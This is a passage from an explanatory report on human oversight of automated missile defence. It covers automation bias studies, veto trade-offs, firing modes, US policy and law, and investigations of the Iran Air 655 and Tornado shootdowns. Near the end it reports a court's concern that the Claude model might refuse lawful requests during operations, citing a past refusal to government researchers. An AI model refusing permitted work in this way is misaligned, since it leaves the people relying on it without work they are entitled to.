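Later trials have added few public results. In Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of a larger trial in May 2026 was still under way, but that early trends again showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, published after another trial that September, mentions data on operators' workload but gives no performance figures.

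None of these accounts describes a test of missile defence. The second trial resembles weapon-target assignment, but the crews were planning attacks and had minutes to do it. DASH is therefore better evidence that software could help prepare a defence plan before a raid than that it would help a crew during one.

### Stating uncertainty and giving reasons

If the screen shows "hostile, 70 per cent" instead of "hostile", the operator can spend more time on the doubtful tracks. The number is useful only if about 70 per cent of the tracks given that figure turn out to be hostile. A classifier can fail this test badly on a quiet day, as the earlier example showed. Operators in a hurry may also treat every track above some figure as hostile. Showing what is missing may help more, for example that an aircraft has not answered an IFF query and that nobody has yet tried the radio.

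When a system gives reasons, the operator can check them against the data, but reasons take time to produce and read, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a small Brazilian experiment that measured some of these drawbacks, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system in which a language model, running on a laptop without an internet connection, searches a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars and other electronic equipment. They gave the same ten multiple-choice questions to the system and to four Air Force image analysts, who could consult the manual.

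The system scored 8 out of 10 in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. When it also wrote a justification of two to four lines, it scored the same but took 20.3 minutes. A smaller model was faster, but its score fell from 7 to 5 when it had to justify its answers. The researchers also changed a setting that controls randomness, so the justifications may not explain the whole drop.

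The system scored 8, matching only the lowest of the four analysts, although Dantas and colleagues describe it as matching the human score. The other three analysts answered every question correctly. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average, but the one who scored 8 took only 15, less than the system took with justifications. No analyst used the system, so the pilot does not show whether it would help them, which the researchers plan to test next. The task was also very different from missile defence, since nobody had to judge a moving object or make a decision in seconds.

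### If the operator does nothing

A busy operator will sometimes fail to respond in time, so designers have to decide whether the system then fires or holds fire. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 20 are wrong, and the operator does not respond to 100 of them in time. If errors are spread evenly, 98 of those 100 are correct and 2 are wrong. A system that fires by default would carry out 98 valid engagements and 2 mistaken ones, while one that holds fire would carry out none of them.

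Firing by default looks better on these numbers unless mistakenly firing is about 50 times as harmful as failing to fire at a real threat. It could be that harmful if the mistake kills the passengers of an airliner. Errors may also cluster in large attacks, when operators fall behind and jamming and debris make the software less reliable. A sensible compromise is to set the default by type of target, so that the system fires at a ballistic missile heading for a town but holds fire on anything that could carry people. The choice also depends on legal requirements for human judgement and on who holds engagement authority.

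The screen has to show the default action, whatever it is, and the time left before the system takes it. An operator who knows that the system will fire in six seconds can deal with that track first.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead an operator to approve a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to miss a real threat because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). Accepting the software's classification was one of the problems when US Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

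Better software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, since someone who has checked 200 recommendations without finding a mistake has little reason to check the next one carefully.

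Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They surveyed the cadets in May 2025 and took the public sample from a 2022 survey, choosing people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

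The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it and the public 18 per cent, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The second pair of figures is more useful to an evaluator because it shows how people respond when the machine is wrong.

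The two groups seemed about equally likely to reject good advice, cadets in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, but these figures may be much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, would produce about 519 rounds with advice before any were excluded, and the analysis includes 516. The public sample shows the same pattern. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice agreed with the first answer, and to count participants who rightly kept that answer as having rejected the advice.

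The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description had little effect on the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets trust advice for good reasons. That would be true in service if the description were accurate, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Cadets might therefore be more easily misled than the public by a false claim of extensive testing.

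It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and familiarity with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. Allowing for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups. The study did not test errors of omission or missile defence, and its participants were students looking at pictures. The advice they received was wrong about half the time, so the study does not show how the cadets would treat software that was right 98 per cent of the time.

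### Long watches, sudden takeovers and lost skill

Supervising reliable software mostly means watching it work, which people do badly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, studying why radar operators missed faint signals, had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half-hour. An air defence crew may watch for months without seeing a hostile track.

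Operators find it harder to take over when software fails than to do the work throughout, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who has been tracking an aircraft for five minutes already knows that it turned away when someone called it by radio, but one who has just taken over has to learn this from the screen before deciding whether to fire. If that takes 15 of the 20 seconds available, only 5 are left for the decision.

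Skills also fade without practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work on which people would have practised and leaves them the cases it cannot handle, which are usually the hardest. A crew that always accepts the computer's assignments may be slow and inaccurate when it has to make its own.

One remedy is to leave people some of the work, such as having the operator classify a track before seeing the software's answer. This keeps the operator informed and provides a second opinion that the software has not influenced, but it adds several seconds per track. Operators can spare that time on a quiet day but probably not in a mass attack. Regular drills without the software take no time during an engagement. An evaluator can use them to measure how quickly a crew takes over, and can repeat the test after several months to see whether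 the crew's skill has declined.

### What a veto buys

A human veto is worth having if the mistaken engagements it prevents would do more harm than the loss of the valid ones it blocks. Suppose the operator now reviews all of the same 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and rejects half of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the 980 sound ones. The veto then prevents 10 mistaken engagements and blocks about 29 valid ones, or 2.9 for every mistake prevented.

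Most people would accept losing 29 valid engagements if every mistaken shot the veto prevented would have hit an airliner, but the veto does more harm than good if those shots would only have wasted interceptors on debris. With interceptors that hit 70 per cent of the time, losing 29 valid engagements lets about 20 missiles past this battery that it would otherwise have destroyed. The harm is smaller if another battery can still engage them. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the 20 errors are, as well as their number.

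The exchange gets worse as the software improves, if the operator's own error rates stay the same.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors stopped | Valid engagements lost | Lost for each error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 12 |

With only 5 errors per 1,000, the operator has far fewer errors to catch but still loses about as many valid engagements as before. Automation bias could further reduce the share of errors the operator catches.

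If reviewing each recommendation also delays firing so that 2 per cent of the approved valid engagements come too late, the defence loses another 19 valid engagements. That brings the total lost to about 48, or nearly 5 for every error stopped.

Having the operator review only the doubtful cases can considerably improve the balance between errors stopped and valid engagements lost. Suppose the 100 recommendations that the software rates as least certain contain 16 of the 20 errors, and the operator reviews only those. At the same rates, the veto stops 8 errors and loses between 2 and 3 valid engagements. Even if the operator rejected 10 per cent of the sound recommendations in this group, only about 8 valid engagements would be lost. However, nobody reviews the other four errors, which could include an airliner identified as hostile with high confidence.

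### What "human in the loop" leaves out

Officials often answer concerns about military AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This identifies who decides, but not how much time operators have, what they can see or how often they catch a mistake.

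Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without showing that it is. The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where sensors measure the effect of each action and the controller adjusts the next one. Wilson and colleagues say that most AI decision systems lack this feedback. Missile defence has some, since radars observe the result of each shot and the crew can fire again, but it arrives too late to correct a shot at the wrong aircraft.

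Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment, but it cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies. The review found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were in decision tasks and the gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and to improve it when it was not. This fits the table above, in which the same veto becomes less useful as the software improves.

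The review does not show that crews should give up their veto. It compares human-machine teams with the better of the human or machine alone, so a crew may still do better with software than without it. Its average also covers errors in general, whereas defenders may accept more missed missiles to avoid shooting down one airliner. The findings do mean that sellers cannot assume adding a person makes a system safer. Wilson and colleagues want designers to specify who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

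### Measuring the crew and the software together

An evaluator can measure what a crew contributes by planting errors in an exercise. The software presents mostly sound recommendations and a few wrong ones, such as firing on a friendly aircraft that has been labelled hostile. The evaluator records how many of the wrong recommendations the crew stops and how many of the sound ones it rejects, which gives both rates in the veto example.

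Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who expect frequent mistakes check more carefully. If 2 per cent of recommendations contain planted errors, a test with 50 errors requires 2,500 recommendations, or about 14 hours at three a minute, so the evaluator has to spread them over several crews and sessions. A shorter test gives a less precise estimate. If a crew catches 10 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 27 and 73 per cent.

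A crew that averages 12 seconds per decision can still miss a 20-second limit if one decision in ten takes 30 seconds. Alongside the average, the evaluator should therefore report the share of decisions that come too late, separately for quiet periods and large raids. Very short decision times can also be a warning, because operators who approve doubtful recommendations as quickly as clear ones are probably not checking either.

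Evaluators learn little from the overall rate at which operators agree with the software. In the veto example, an operator who approved everything would be right 98 per cent of the time and would never stop an error. A more useful measure compares how often operators accept the software's errors with how often similar operators make the same errors without it. Suppose 10 per cent of unaided operators misidentify a particular airliner as hostile, but 35 per cent do so after the software labels it hostile. The label has then misled about a quarter of the operators. The evaluator can repeat the test with a different display to see whether that share falls.

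## Deciding who or what may authorise firing

A veto is useful only if the system leaves time to use it, which depends on who holds engagement authority. A commander can keep that authority, pass it to a crew, or set conditions under which the equipment fires automatically. Weapons in service have offered these choices for decades, so the current argument is mostly about how widely to use automatic fire and who may permit it.

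### Firing modes in service

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that get past its other defences. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at targets within roughly 1.5 km, a distance that a missile flying at 300 m/s covers in five seconds. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, uses an object's speed and course to classify it as a threat or not, fires and checks the result, all without a separate order. The crew can also set it to wait for an operator's permission to fire.

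Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must order each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. A crew can use automatic mode for ballistic missiles while keeping semi-automatic mode for aircraft.

The Aegis system on US warships lets the crew store conditional rules, called doctrine statements, that set how it treats each kind of track. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the Aegis modes in *Army of None* (2018). In the most automated mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever meets the stored conditions unless a person intervenes. A physical switch can block all firing.

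Crews also work under a weapons control status, which a higher commander sets and can change during the day. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. In the earlier IFF example, only one of the five silent aircraft was hostile. A crew could be allowed to fire at all five under "weapons free", but would need more evidence than silence under "weapons tight".

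Someone must also decide in advance what happens when a battery loses contact with its headquarters. US air defence doctrine calls such a unit "autonomous", meaning that its own commander takes over responsibility for firing. The term does not refer to software, but a commander who is cut off may rely more on automatic modes and have fewer sensors to check them against.

### Judgement made in advance

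Before a raid, a commander can specify which objects the system may fire at without further approval, mainly by setting limits on speed, type of target, area and time. Setting these limits beforehand gives the commander time to make judgements that someone would otherwise have to make in the last few seconds.

Speed is the simplest limit to set on automatic fire. No aircraft in service reaches 1 km/s, so a rule that allows automatic fire only above that speed excludes every airliner and fighter, provided the track is accurate. But a ballistic missile with a range of 100 km barely reaches 1 km/s and then slows in the air. To cover it, the commander must lower the limit towards the top speed of the fastest fighters, about 830 m/s. For slower weapons, the commander must combine speed with other limits.

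| Threat | Typical flight | Crewed aircraft that could be confused with it | Limits that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-range ballistic missile | Above 1 km/s, descending steeply | None in service | Speed |
| Rocket with a 10 km range | About 310 m/s on a fixed arc | Fighters, by speed alone | Shape of the path |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile | 250 m/s, a few metres above the water | Low-flying fighters | Speed and height together, plus IFF |
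| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s at low height | Helicopters and light aircraft | Closed airspace, for a short time |

An airliner cruises at about the same speed as the cruise missile in the table, but some 10 km higher, and it slows to about 70 m/s to land. A rule requiring both high speed and very low height therefore excludes airliners, but not a fighter returning to its ship at low level. Against drones, the commander has to close the airspace and tell everyone who might fly there, which is easier around a base at war than around a city.

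A time limit on automatic fire reduces the number of friendly aircraft exposed to a mistaken shot. Suppose six friendly aircraft pass a battery every hour, and one in 1,000 wrongly meets the conditions for automatic fire. If the crew leaves automatic fire on all day, 144 aircraft pass and the chance of at least one mistaken shot is about 13 per cent. If permission expires after two hours, only 12 pass and the chance falls to about 1.2 per cent. A commander can also cap the number of shots, for example by requiring new approval after the first four.

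All of these limits depend on the tracking software being accurate. If two tracks swap labels, or a false track appears to move at 2 km/s, the system can stay within every limit and still fire when it should not. Limits also go out of date, as when an ambulance helicopter enters airspace that was empty when the commander closed it. An evaluator should find out who approved each limit, when it expires and how quickly the crew can change it.

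### The case for letting machines fire first

Supporters of giving automated systems more authority to fire argue that human operators are too slow and too few. At a missile defence symposium in August 2025, Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, described "moving the human from 'in the loop' to 'on the loop'" for fire control. According to Defense One, he said this could cut the number of people needed from a dozen to two. Simple arithmetic supports part of his case. If 50 missiles arrive over two minutes and each decision takes 12 seconds, approving every shot takes five operators working non-stop. Two operators would have under five seconds for each missile.

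Wald also said that the software would give recommendations, so a person could still approve every shot. Statements about Golden Dome are often ambiguous in the same way. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US military leaders see a key role for AI in the system's command and control, but software can speed up a decision that a person still makes. When Hegseth said that the system "autonomously" eliminated drones and cruise missiles in the June 2026 test, he did not make clear whether anyone had approved the shots.

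The argument for firing without waiting for a person is stronger in boost-phase interception, because waiting requires more interceptors. By the American Physical Society panel's figures, taking 30 seconds to decide cuts the time an interceptor has to reach a Hwasong-18 from about 100 seconds to 70. In a simple model where an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, this halves the area each one can cover, so a defence in orbit needs about twice as many to avoid gaps. For the slower-burning Hwasong-15, the same delay cuts the time from 195 seconds to 165 and requires about 40 per cent more interceptors. CBO's estimate implies that buying space-based interceptors would cost roughly $700 billion, so allowing 30 seconds for a decision could add hundreds of billions of dollars, unless the estimate already includes that delay.

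That half-minute has a purpose, however, because a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can resemble a missile during its first minutes. Preset limits could help by permitting automatic fire only against launches from certain areas during a declared crisis and by excluding announced space launches. But a government would have to set them before knowing what the launch was, and a mistake could start a war.

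### The case for a power to stop

Supervised automation keeps the speed of automatic fire and lets a person intervene. A supervisor with too little time to veto a single shot may still be able to stop a fault that repeats.

Suppose a misaligned sensor makes a battery treat friendly aircraft as hostile, and six of them return to base at one-minute intervals. The battery fires at the first immediately. A supervisor takes 90 seconds to realise what is happening and switch off automatic fire. By then the battery has fired at two aircraft, but the other four are safe. Without a supervisor, it would have fired at all six.

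A useful stop control has to be able to switch off the automatic firing mode as well as cancel an individual shot, and it has to work when the crew is busy and the data link is down. If the interceptor can receive a command to destroy itself in flight, the supervisor has a few more seconds to stop the shot. Supervision is weakest when mistakes are rare and unrelated, because stopping the system after the first mistake then prevents no others.

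### The case for approving each engagement

A person who approves each shot may catch an error that the software cannot. Shooting down an aircraft by mistake is irreversible, so even a modest chance of preventing it may justify a delay. The argument for human approval is strongest where there are few decisions and enough time to make them. Midcourse defence against ICBMs meets both conditions, so automatic launch authority would save little time there.

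Supporters of individual approval can argue that the shortage of operators in a mass attack is partly a choice, because an armed force that wants five people approving shots can train and pay for five. It can also let a crew approve a group of targets at once, such as all the rockets from one launch site, although the approval then covers any track that the software has wrongly put in the group. Neither measure helps when a single missile leaves only 2.5 seconds to respond.

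### Where the positions part

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because each is strongest against a different threat. Most people would accept a gun firing without individual approval when it has five seconds to stop a missile, but few would want automatic fire at every silent aircraft near an airport. People disagree most about cruise missiles and drones, which fly like crewed aircraft and may leave operators one or two minutes to decide.

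Exercises could largely settle whether a late veto helps. Testers could repeat the planted-error exercise with 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds to respond. If crews catch almost none of the errors at 5 seconds, a contractual promise of human control at that speed offers little protection. Automation bias would make the result worse.

The risk of hitting a crewed aircraft depends on the preset limits and on who else uses the airspace. A rule that is safe at sea in wartime may be dangerous over a city where airlines still fly. The next section examines accidents that show this risk is real.

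Responsibility is harder to settle by testing. If a system fires within approved limits and kills airline passengers, the operator may have had no chance to prevent it. Blame could fall on the commander who set the limits, the officer who switched on automatic fire, or the engineers and officials who tested the software. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the machine. Requiring a named person to approve the limits, and recording what they knew, would make it harder to shift blame onto the operator.

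### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that they allow an "appropriate" level of human judgement over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

Several of its requirements resemble the preset limits above. A system must complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or prompt its operators for further instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Developers must test it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

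Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries must approve each stage, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The exemption for supervised local defence applies to time-critical attacks, which leave very little time to respond, and saturation attacks, which overwhelm the defence with numbers. It covers only systems that fire at equipment, not people. The system must be defending an installation or vehicle with people in it, although a separate provision covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. Phalanx on a crewed ship fits this description, as does Patriot when it fires automatically at missiles aimed at its own base. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

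The exemption was written for local defence and does not clearly cover the defence of a whole continent. An orbital interceptor that fired automatically at a missile over North Korea would probably need the senior review. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to crewed aircraft, which are equipment but have people inside.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News later reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report. The doctrine describes a move from humans initiating actions, as they do now, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for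 following the law of war.

The text shows how military planners expect targeting to develop, but it does not authorise any battery to fire automatically. It covers targeting in general, while air and missile defence has its own doctrine. It also does not contain the ethical guidelines it describes as necessary.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". That can be true only if "AI" excludes the fixed rules that Phalanx and Aegis have long used to select and strike targets in their automatic modes. A buyer therefore cannot infer from such a statement whether a particular defence can select and fire at targets on its own.

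The presidential memorandum of 5 June allowed 90 days, until 3 September, for updating Directive 3000.09. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes the president's wider aim as getting the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public policy.

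Congress has moved towards firmer rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an engagement, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI and autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. That ban would not affect US interceptors, which carry no nuclear warheads.

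For missile defence, the bill's records and register could matter more than its stop control. A designer can meet a requirement for "ways to intervene" by adding a stop button, even if operators would have no time to press it. Records of near misses would show how often the software came close to firing at the wrong object, and evaluators now have little public evidence of this. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational testing office more to check, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

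None of this was law by early December. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, while the Senate failed to open debate on the committee's version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress must start again.

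Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, set out in a memo published on 3 December. The command would affect who buys and uses autonomous systems, but the published milestones do not settle who may authorise a missile defence shot.

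### The law of armed conflict

International law has no general rule that a person must approve each shot. Its rules on attacks can still cover firing an interceptor, because the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against an enemy "whether in offence or in defence". The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts many of the underlying rules as binding custom.

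Three of these rules matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire at military targets and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to check the target and to cancel an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian.

An incoming missile is clearly a military target with nobody on board. The legal difficulties come from misidentified aircraft and from debris, which can fall on the people the defence is protecting. A commander can plan for debris by mapping in advance where intercepts would do least harm. The law also requires feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A ten-second check may be feasible with two minutes left but not with five seconds left. But a government that chose a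 system with too few operators may find it harder to argue that no check was feasible.

The Pentagon's legal manual holds that these duties fall on people, not weapons, so a commander who switches on automatic fire must have good grounds to expect it to stay within the law in the conditions at hand. An honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a war crime, so a wrongful shootdown may leave no individual criminally liable, although the state can still owe compensation.

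### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, its review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group doing this work will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

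Most countries supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". The convention works by consensus, so the same states can block a binding result in 2028.

Even a strict treaty might leave most missile defence in place. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed since 2021 restrictions on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use, along with supervision that allows timely intervention. A gun that fires only at missiles near a warship could probably meet these conditions, which would legally require the limits that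 a careful commander already sets.

### The missile question between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's terms of use can also influence how a defence uses its software. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, came into conflict with the Pentagon over such terms in 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it said Claude could not yet carry out reliably.

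During the talks, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes hypersonic missiles, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* dates it to January 2026 and describes an ICBM.

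The two sides also disagree about the answer. A defence official said it amounted to telling the Pentagon to call Anthropic and work something out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. People familiar with the company's view told Albergotti that it had offered to exempt missile defence from its ban on autonomous weapons. No public recording or transcript has settled the matter.

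The exchange was an odd test of the contract because Anthropic had no means of blocking a shot. The court treats as undisputed that Anthropic's restrictions for the Pentagon were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A language model also has no obvious role in the last seconds of an intercept. The practical dispute was about who decides which uses count as missile defence. Anthropic offered exceptions to a rule, but the Pentagon objected to needing exceptions at all, with one official telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

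After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results.

In the California case, the judge ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first law had no proper basis. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

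On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not require hostile intent. They found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, causing deaths. Their evidence included the model's refusal to answer researchers at one government agency, which appears to be an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, staff there were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

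The incident is weak evidence about how the government version would behave, but a buyer can test for refusals. A model may refuse a lawful request even if the contract permits it, especially if the request is about weapons. A buyer needs to test the exact version it will field on realistic missile defence tasks, repeat the test after each update, and keep a way to operate without the model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage companies from setting safety limits (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge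 DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

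## What investigations of mistaken shootdowns found

After a mistaken shootdown, an investigator has to establish what the sensors reported, what the software concluded, what the operator saw, how much time the crew had and who could have stopped the shot. The remedy depends on the answers. A misaligned radar needs maintenance, while an operator's misreading of correct data calls for a better display or more training. The answers varied widely across five episodes between 1988 and 2026, although the public evidence is much better for some than for others.

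### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was confronting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

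*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, recounts that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, while the crew reported it descending towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry, the Fogarty report, attributed the error mainly to human error under stress. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit. An operator added to the confusion by reading a military IFF code that probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

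*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out in their heads or on paper by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had pressed for an indicator of altitude change. After the accident, Morrison and colleagues tested a prototype display that used an arrow to show it.

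A change of track number may also have misled the crew. Vincennes had labelled the airliner 4474, and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. According to a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, the software matched the two tracks to one aircraft and kept the number 4131. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on Vincennes who asked about 4474 would have received the falling altitude of that other aircraft. If so, the software correctly removed a duplicate track but did not alert the crew to the change of number. The reconstruction is plausible but unproven, and some crew members may instead have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for its altitude.

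The captain had the authority to fire and could have waited. The commander of the Sides was watching the same aircraft and had judged that it was not a threat, but his assessment did not change the outcome.

### A Tornado with a silent transponder

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

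The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

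The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit may have given no warning. The battery also could not use one of the simpler IFF codes, because nobody had loaded it. The inquiry considered that the missing code made the accident more likely, although the code would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

The battery also had limited information about the airspace around it. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. With better communications, the crew might have learned that the track was a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

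The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that believes a missile is approaching its own radar has a strong reason not to wait. The Ministry of Defence says Patriot crews were trained to engage early and trust the system. They had little training in recognising false alarms.

The American investigation also found no negligence by the crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure. The British inquiry, however, listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's settings, rules, training or procedures. Repairing every transponder would not rule out a repeat, because the software could still mistake a descending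 aircraft for a missile whenever a transponder failed.

### An order to get ready

The second shootdown, in early April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's later study of Patriot crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains how a safeguard introduced after the Tornado's loss contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown.

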